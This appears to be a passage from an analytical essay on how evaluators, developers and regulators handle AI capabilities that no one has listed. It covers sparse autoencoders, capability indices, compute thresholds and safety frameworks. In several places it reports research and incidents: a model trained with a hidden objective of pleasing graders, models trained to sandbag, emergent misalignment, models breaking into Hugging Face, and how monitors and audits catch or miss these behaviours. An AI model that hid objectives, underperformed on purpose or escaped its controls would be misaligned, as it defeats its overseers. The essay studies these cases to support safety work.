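*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub> + …

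Training penalises the autoencoder both for errors in the rebuilt activations and for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths *z* are zero. After training, a person or a language model reads the passages where each direction is most active and labels it. Researchers can check a direction's label by increasing or decreasing its strength and seeing how the output changes.

Researchers don't have to specify in advance which features an autoencoder should find. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, security flaws in code and the production of biological weapons. When they strengthened a feature for scam emails, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. But they warned against concluding much from the existence of such features, since knowing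 about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### How much is missing from the list?

One way to measure coverage is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. When Cunningham and colleagues did this with a very small model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. That is roughly like going from choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 40.

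Much larger autoencoders also lose a lot of information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes several that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations, the largest with 16 million features. When that autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The abilities that set GPT-4 apart from weaker models may well depend on what the autoencoder left out, and evaluators most need to know about those abilities.

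Rarer concepts are more likely to be missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. That dictionary had room for 34 million features, of which about 12 million became active in a large sample of text. A concept that came up roughly once in 12 million words had an even chance of getting its own feature. For a concept that comes up once in a billion words to have the same chance, the dictionary would need about a billion active features. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature with their methods would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

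A dictionary can contain information that no single feature represents. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but someone reading a list of labels would have to think of combining them.

Nobody has a true list of a real model's features to check an autoencoder's results against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They tested four types of autoencoder. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. These percentages may not carry over to language models, because the artificial features pointed in random directions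 and real ones may not. The bias towards common features probably does carry over, because Anthropic's researchers saw it too.

Even the usual measure of coverage, the share of variation in activations that an autoencoder explains, can mislead. In many models, most of this variation lies along a single direction, so an autoencoder that reconstructs that direction well gets an excellent score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the unexplained share to about 22%.

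Delisle and Tan also trained several autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points. Even with their correction, only 44–68% of the features in one run had a close match in another. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate populations. If two surveys each catch fish at random from a lake, the share of the second catch that was also in the first estimates the share of the lake's fish that the first survey caught. By that reasoning, each run found 44–68% of the features. But common features are easier to find in every run, which makes coverage look better than it is, while some unmatched features may be accidents of training that don't belong on the list.

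There may also be no single correct list. One feature for San Francisco in Anthropic's smallest dictionary became eleven more specific features in the largest. Here too, "complete" has no definite meaning until someone decides what counts as a kind.

### Can anyone read the labels?

Labelling the 12 million active features in one layer of one model would take a person 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, at one minute per feature. So researchers mostly use language models to write the labels. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict when the feature would be active on other text. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the label is useless. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. These features were still easier to interpret than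 those other methods found.

Newer scores are much higher, but it isn't clear what they show. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they kept some parts random or nearly random. On an automated interpretability test, the ordinary ones scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. The comparison is less damaging to autoencoders than it seems, though, because one of the most successful partly random versions could still learn a lot. It could turn each direction up to 37 degrees away from its random starting point.

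Automatic labelling also means relying on one AI system to describe another. Olah worries about whether people should trust the system doing the auditing. The same concern applies to activation oracles, language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports strong results in detecting hidden knowledge and dangerous behaviour with these oracles. But it warns that an oracle can give a plausible explanation that has nothing to do with how the examined model reached its answer.

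### A capability may not be a feature

Even a complete and correctly labelled list might not show what a model can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was true and would help anyone playing against the program, but the code contained no rule telling it to do this. The habit came from many other rules working together.

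*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, criticises the strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe. It argues that this strategy depends on a strong version of the idea that models compute with features, and that this version is probably false, though weaker versions are probably true.

A harmful capability could also be a combination of harmless features. The model that stole money by editing a supplier's bank details needed only ordinary bookkeeping concepts. Evaluators would struggle to check every combination, because 12 million features form about 72 trillion pairs, and most tasks need more than two features.

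Long tasks make this harder. An autoencoder describes the activations at one layer for one token at a time, whereas a simulated network attack can take a model tens of millions of tokens. During the attack, the model can write notes, run programs and react to what it finds, so its success depends partly on things outside the model.

The researchers who proposed the idea in 2022 knew that checking for bad features wouldn't be enough, because they expected any model that understands the world to represent unpleasant things. They suggested aiming for subtler claims, for example that features for deception play no part in certain circuits (sets of connected features that carry out a computation). Researchers have traced some circuits, but these are much simpler than what a model would use to break into a network. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, followed a feature that predicts a closing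 bracket back to earlier features for things that often appear in brackets, such as dates and acronyms.

### Unknown concepts

Several 2025 studies found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler tools. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that simple methods were better at steering a model towards a chosen concept. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to classify text under difficult conditions, such as having few examples, and found no consistent advantage over standard methods. A team at Google DeepMind got better results with ordinary probes when detecting harmful requests, and cut back its work on autoencoders.

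*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) replies that these tasks all start with a known concept. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a probe on them, so it isn't surprising that the probe works better. Autoencoders produce concepts that nobody supplied, and the paper argues that this makes them powerful for discovery, such as finding unsuspected factors that bias a model's outputs. If that is right, the negative results are weak evidence about whether autoencoders can help find unanticipated capabilities.

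Research on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello shows why it helps not to choose the concepts in advance. Researchers first looked for a simple representation of which squares held black and white pieces, and didn't find one. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that the network did represent the board simply, but in terms of the current player's pieces and the opponent's. They found this without an autoencoder, but an autoencoder wouldn't have started by assuming that the network tracked black and white. By contrast, Srivastava's theorem on white-box access assumes that the tester already has a probe for the right hidden state.

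An obvious objection is that imagination would still limit how people interpret unlabelled features, instead of which tests they think of. Someone has to work out what feature number 8,341,207 stands for and realise that it matters. People can see the answer and still dismiss it, as with the sketch of the air conditioner.

I think this reply is half right.

Recognising a danger is usually easier than thinking of it, and a feature comes with passages that activate it. People can even learn a concept that has no name. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and all four got better at solving similar positions. But the grandmasters were experts and knew the positions were worth studying, while an evaluator with millions of features doesn't know which ones to study.

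### Searching for something planted

Auditing exercises test whether people can find a hidden property without knowing what it is. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted would score well with the automated systems that grade answers during training, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it using autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

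This is encouraging, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the internals, so the result doesn't show how much the internals contributed. The hidden property was also a tendency rather than a capability, and the teams had good reason to expect to find something.

A later exercise involving the UK's AI Security Institute was closer to capability testing. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them but couldn't do so reliably. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising than black-box ones but had weaknesses. Training the models on a single correct example consistently restored the hidden performance, although it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, which could cause false alarms. In this case, better elicitation worked better than inspection, but testers had to know which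 task to try.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Evaluators can shorten the list by looking only at what changed between two versions of a model. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI studied models that began to misbehave on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They compared feature activity before and after that training, and found that one feature that had become more active was associated with morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the retrained model behave better. The researchers didn't have to suggest this feature in advance, but they already knew about the behaviour they were trying to explain.

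Comparisons can give false leads. Julian Minder and colleagues examined a method that learns one shared dictionary for two versions of a model. It marked many features as new that the earlier version also had. A comparison could also miss a large change in ability. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally turned a Firefox flaw into a working attack, so it presumably represented most of the relevant concepts. Mythos Preview may have succeeded far more often by using similar concepts better. If so, a list of new features would have shown little of the change.

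### What an absent feature is worth

The formula for an empty search applies here too. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and that the capability would have its own feature, which they would certainly recognise. If the dictionary has a 60% chance of including that feature, as with the London boroughs, not finding the feature lowers the probability of the capability to 29%. If the chance is 9%, as for the weaker autoencoders on artificial data, the probability falls only to 48%. Both results are too low, because a capability may have no feature of its own, and evaluators may misread the label if it does.

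Finding a suspicious feature is more useful, because evaluators can then write a test for it or start an automated search from it. If someone had noticed a feature that became active when a model read unsigned drafts by well-known writers, they might have tested, before Piper did, whether the model could name the writers. They would still have needed the test, since a feature that responds to a writer's style doesn't show that the model can name the writer.

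## Can a measure of general ability set a limit on the capabilities nobody listed?

Automated searches and inspection of a model's internals try to find capabilities that nobody listed, while a measure of general ability might set a limit on them without finding any. If a model's abilities rise together, evaluators can measure its overall ability and infer roughly how well it would do on tasks they never tested. Suppose a new model is no more able overall than one that millions of people have used for a year without a disaster. The new model is then unlikely to have a dangerous capability that the old one lacked, and nobody has to work out what that capability might be.

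The argument from general ability is the most serious reply to the claim that passing tests is evidence only about the capabilities tested. It depends on how strongly abilities are correlated and on how much people have learned from the older model.

### One score from many benchmarks

The best-known measure of general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A plain average wouldn't work because developers test their models on different benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones.

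Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score, from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. The table shows this for two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

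| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at capability 140 | At 145 | At 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% |

Software looks for the model capabilities, test difficulties and test slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Researchers can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take.

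The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The essay also objects that a tendency to do well on benchmarks distorts the picture of general capability. Models can still be ranked, but both problems matter to anyone who wants to use the ranking as a limit.

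### What one number leaves out

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a single shared factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among dozens of language models. Statisticians calculate variation from squared differences, so the differences in scores that this factor leaves unexplained are typically about half as large as those it explains (the square root of 20/80). The models in that study ranged from weak to strong. Leading models are much closer to one another in overall ability, so the unexplained differences probably account for more of the variation among them.

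Suppose an index is simply the average of a model's level in ten fields.

| | Level in chemistry | Level in each of the other nine fields | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, in wide use | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| New model | 168 | 148 | 150 |

The new model is no more able overall than the old one, but on a chemistry test with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, it should score 83% and the old model 12%. If the index had left out chemistry, the new model would have scored 148 and looked slightly weaker than the old one.

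Evaluators could allow for uneven ability by measuring how much models' scores in individual fields usually differ from their overall level. Say the deviations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model would then be at least 15 points above its overall level in only about one field in 740. But the limit has to hold in every field at once. With 100 independent fields, there is a 13% chance that the model is that far ahead in at least one, and with 1,000 fields the chance is 74%. Nobody knows how many separate fields there are, largely because nobody can list all the capabilities. Developers also train heavily for particular skills, so large deviations may be more common than a bell curve predicts.

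Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* measures how far a model's ability in one field departs from its overall ability. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates the model's capability from that field's benchmarks alone. A model with a maths score of 160 and an overall score of 155 is as good at maths as one would expect of a model scoring 160 overall. This method works only in fields that have benchmarks. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a hacking version. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also cautions that the faster progress it measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

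### Hacking ability against overall ability

Hacking provided a test of the idea in 2026. For over a year before that, models had improved at hacking and software engineering at roughly the same rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. One would expect similar rates if a shared factor drives both skills.

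Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the hacking trend. AISI couldn't establish by how much, because its test suite was nearly too easy for them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. AISI doesn't know whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

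The general index had no comparable break. The record score in Epoch AI's table rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. An evaluator who relied on the index would have expected ordinary progress in everything, including hacking.

Epoch AI has published an overall score for GPT-5.5 but not for Mythos Preview, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. Compared with a straight line through the record overall scores, the standard version of GPT-5.5 was about a month behind the trend and the Pro version about a month ahead. On the separate hacking index, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months. GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have been further ahead in hacking than in general ability, but only by months. Some of that difference could be noise, because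 the interval around its overall score is five points wide, which is equivalent to more than four months of progress.

#### Was Mythos Preview a jump overall?

If Mythos Preview improved sharply at everything, its hacking skills are weaker evidence against the theory that abilities rise together. Anthropic built its own version of the index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It then compared how fast its best models improved before and after three different points. Progress leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the point chosen.

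The range is wide partly because a late split leaves very few models after it. Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and it acknowledges that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look more or less exceptional.

Others were less impressed. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that outside parties believed Mythos Preview was on trend on Epoch AI's index, but noted that Anthropic's version complicates this. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the model isn't a break in the trend, given its greater size and the time that had passed. But he thinks the renewed ability to build larger models is effectively a break.

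Anthropic gave clearer figures when it released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The trend line through its earlier models' general ability scores rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1 point above that line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. On the hacking index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Taken at face value, these figures mean that most of the jump in hacking was part of a general jump, which moderately supports the theory.

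It is less useful to anyone who wants a limit. Only Anthropic had the internal benchmarks, and it could use them only on a model it had already trained. A lead of a few months can also include a large gain in one capability. Mythos Preview reliably succeeded at attacking Firefox, while Claude Opus 4.6 had rarely done so. The formula allows for this, because on a benchmark with a slope of 0.5, a rise of eight points can take a model's score from 12% to 88%.

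### Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

Developers don't need a firm limit if they can count on a warning. The warning would be a precursor capability, an easier one that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. While a model lacks the precursor, they assume that it and any slightly more capable successor also lack the dangerous capability. The distance between the two capabilities is the safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea stated openly in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, and implied in OpenAI's.

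Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 14 index points a year and it tests them every three months, so they gain 3.5 points between tests. If the precursor appears six points before the danger, at least one test will fall between the two, and the company will have at least two months to respond.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected. If it is only two points, there is a 43% chance that no test falls within it, and the company finds both capabilities together. More frequent testing would help with this, but not in their other case, in which the precursor doesn't come first. A third factor may produce both capabilities at once. For example, a better elicitation method could improve a model's performance on both the easy task and the dangerous one.

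What people find easy is also a poor guide to what a model will learn first. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

Capability also increases in steps from one real model to the next, and a step can be larger than the buffer. In hindsight, Claude Opus 4.6's two successful attacks on Firefox look like a precursor of Mythos Preview's reliable ones. But Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days after the company released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026.

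A capability that nobody has named raises a more basic difficulty, because testers have to know what a danger is before they can choose a precursor for it. Some precursors are broad enough to partly avoid this problem. For example, many harmful projects would need a system that can work alone for days, so a model that loses track after an hour is less worrying in many fields. But testers would still have to show that unlisted dangers also require this ability.

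### Training compute as a legal threshold

Lawmakers have used training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, as an even simpler stand-in for unknown capabilities. More training compute generally makes a model better at many things, developers can estimate it before training begins, and a law based on it doesn't have to name specific dangers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> and includes compute used for later fine-tuning.

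A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each parameter (weight) the model uses. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the European threshold.

This figure tracks ability only loosely, as three older models show. The compute figure for Llama is Meta's own. The one for DeepSeek-V3 comes from applying the rule of thumb to the 37 billion parameters the model uses for each token and the 14.8 trillion tokens it trained on. The scores are from Epoch AI.

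| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 129.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | slightly more than V3 | 139.7 |

Llama is well over the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth as much computing and is well under the threshold, yet it scores higher because its training was more efficient. DeepSeek then made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason at length before answering. This took comparatively little extra computing but raised the score by 6.6 points, nearly six months of progress at the recent rate.

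Reasoning also weakens training-compute thresholds, because they don't count the computing a model uses while it works. Two companies can run the same model with very different token budgets. When AISI raised the budget, the best models it tested could complete much longer hacking tasks. As Barnett and Thiergart observe, a dangerous capability could therefore appear without any increase in training compute.

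Outsiders often can't tell how much computation went into training a model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at 62 systems and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones (those whose weights are secret), including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. A regulator may be able to demand the compute figure from a developer, but independent researchers can't easily check whether the threshold still picks out the most capable models.

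The laws don't treat a model below the threshold as proven safe, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons. A compute threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to scrutinize before anyone knows what they can do. But it is a weak limit on what models below it can do, and each improvement in training efficiency makes it weaker.

### Experience with models already in use

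Months of public use can reveal dangers that no evaluator imagined, because millions of people, including some criminals, try their own ideas. If a model has handled a billion conversations and none led to a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three catastrophes per billion conversations.

That rate holds only for similar conditions. The company was filtering requests and banning accounts, and attackers had only the tools of the time. The rate also counts only catastrophes that people noticed and traced to the model. It may not apply to stolen weights, better scaffolding, or even an update of the same model. AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better than the one it had tested earlier and completed a simulated network that no model had finished before.

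Some people used this kind of argument to play down Mythos Preview, noting that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had not led to a cyber catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to full marks. Two models can get similar scores on such a benchmark even if one is much more capable. With a slope of 0.21, a model 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty should score 96% and one 25 points above it should score 99.5%, though the stronger model is more than eight months ahead at the recent rate of progress. On newer and harder benchmarks, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had also been out for only seven weeks when Epoch AI published this analysis.

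The argument from experience is much stronger for a model that is clearly behind the leaders. Suppose a small company's model scored 145 in late 2026, more than a year after GPT-5 reached 150. The company should still check whether the model is unusually strong in any one field, especially one it was trained for. But the company could reasonably consider an unlisted and unprecedented danger unlikely without having to imagine it first.

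This reasoning can't be applied to the first model beyond the previous frontier, because nobody has experience with a model that capable. When Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, its policy requires it to publish an account of how the new model changes the analysis. Mythos Preview met that condition. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it needed new evidence to support this, because Opus 4.6's safe record wasn't enough.

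Developers could try to advance in steps so small that each model is barely more capable than one with a long safe record, but they haven't been leaving time for such records to build up. Between December 2025 and June 2026, a new model took the top place on Epoch AI's index every 45 days on average, so the previous leader had typically been in public use for only about six weeks. Restricted releases provide even less experience. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's index, but only the company's staff and selected partners had used Mythos Preview.

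## What do developers and governments do about capabilities that are not on their lists?

Developers have to decide what to do with each new model long before anyone has much experience with it. The largest companies have written policies for these decisions, and several governments have passed laws. Nearly all of these policies and laws list dangers and attach duties to each one. They differ in how they handle dangers that aren't listed, and surprises in 2026 tested some of the policies.

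### OpenAI's changing list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. Each category has four risk levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category once safeguards were in place.

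In a section on unknown unknowns, OpenAI called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive". The company had looked for the smallest set of warning signs that would cover "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision". It promised to keep following research and watching for misuse in case the list needed a new category. But the release rule depended only on scores in the existing categories, so a new danger couldn't block a release until OpenAI had named it and decided how to grade it.

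The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), starts from the belief that only a limited number of capabilities could pose new risks of severe harm. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- Someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm.
- The company can build or adopt tests that closely track the danger.
- The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
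- Nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The second criterion can keep a plausible and severe danger off the main list because nobody knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in separate "research categories", which it studies without setting formal thresholds. These categories include sandbagging and the ability to undermine safeguards. The company reviews its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant.

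Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI removed the framework's section on unknown unknowns. He says OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once the unknowns become known, which he thinks defeats the purpose. OpenAI did drop an explicit promise to keep looking for unknown dangers, but he overstates how much the old version protected against them, since it didn't set a risk level for them either.

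OpenAI now has a third list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When it published this document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
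| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | Named |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Named |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Named |
| AI that improves AI | Part of autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control |
| AI that copies itself and resists shutdown | Part of autonomy | Research category | Part of loss of control |

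None of these changes required anyone to discover a new danger. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025 because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI restored it a year later as "harmful manipulation", probably because the EU's code of practice includes that term.

In its document for regulators, OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also says some tests can help rule out a model having reached a new threshold. These claims can both be true if the tested task is a necessary step toward the dangerous capability and much easier than it. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This rule is cautious for listed capabilities, but it can't help with unlisted ones, because nobody asks whether the company can rule them out.

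### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. It still has thresholds, mainly for chemical and biological weapons and for AI systems that can do AI research. It also commits the company to publishing regular risk reports, which must argue for a view of the overall risk from its models. Staff can use these reports to discuss a danger that has no threshold, though the reports don't settle what staff should do about it.

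Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". To choose them, the company considers the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow each one. OpenAI built its 2023 list in much the same way, so both lists depend on which paths people can foresee.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own. Both companies had already thought of the danger and knew roughly the same research. Better imagination wouldn't have resolved their disagreement, which was about whether the danger was severe enough, or measurable enough, to belong on the list.

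### What the law asks for

AI companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also follow a process to identify other large-scale risks from their models, under broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what a model can do. However, the Code ties this testing to the risk under assessment, so a company could explore a model's hacking skills freely without looking at anything else.

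OpenAI's document for regulators describes consulting academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments in the wider search for risks, but it names only the four risks that the Code already lists. Perhaps no other risk was serious enough to include, and the public document is only a summary of a longer one. But we would also expect this result if companies treated the search as a formality.

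California's 2025 law on frontier AI is narrower. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The word "foreseeable" seems to exclude dangers that nobody could have foreseen. But evading control is a broad category, and it would cover a model that escaped by a method nobody had imagined.

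The law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an audit. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

The AI Act's duties after a model's release depend less on foresight. Companies whose models pose systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a major disruption to critical infrastructure, so the duty applies whichever capability caused the harm. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power doesn't depend on a list of capabilities either, but the Commission will often use it only after something has gone wrong.

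### Making the list better

Few testers claim that testing can show a model is safe. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, under its earlier name, as saying that evaluations alone are not sufficient and that it will not designate any system as "safe". The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how a system will perform in the real world.

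CFG compares evaluators to people hunting for Easter eggs without knowing how many there are. One response is to add evaluators who have different ideas of where to look. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in late 2026 OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". Depending on the work, these organisations can see unreleased versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

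Most of these evaluators still have an assigned subject. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models in training. Transluce comes closest to improving a list, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. But those tests cover ways a model might misbehave, and none of the four is assigned to search for skills in fields that OpenAI doesn't track.

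OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and for rules that lawmakers revise as they learn. Revising rules helps with dangers that emerge gradually, but it is too slow when the first sign of a danger is a disaster.

#### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart propose requiring developers that rely on evaluations to publish their assumptions and the reasons for each, including the assumption that they have considered every relevant way their system could cause harm. Developers could keep some details private if publishing them would give attackers ideas. Outside experts would review the reasons, and if they found them inadequate, regulators could stop further development.

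Stating assumptions lets a reviewer challenge them without knowing what the developer missed. Suppose a company writes that its list is complete because 12 biologists and 15 security specialists drew it up. A reviewer can point out that nobody in the group specialized in financial fraud, without having a particular fraud in mind. If a test report simply left fraud out, the reviewer would have little to challenge.

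Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt work on high-risk systems unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Since they think nobody can currently justify the completeness assumption for future autonomous systems, their rule would stop the development of more capable ones, at least until researchers find better methods. Some people would welcome that, but it goes much further than a disclosure rule. A regulator who wanted only disclosure could keep the published assumptions and outside review, and leave out the automatic halt.

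OpenAI has moved some way towards this idea. In its document for regulators, the company says it records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

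### Measures that work without a name

Some safety measures work even if a company doesn't know which of a model's capabilities will cause trouble. The company can limit what the model can reach, monitor what it does, give access to a few people first, and keep the ability to shut it down.

OpenAI relied more on such measures after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. It designed its network controls so that a single failure should not give a model access to the internet. It also expanded its monitoring of models in training and testing. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators.

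The company spends about $20 on monitoring for every $100 of computing it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal between types of work.

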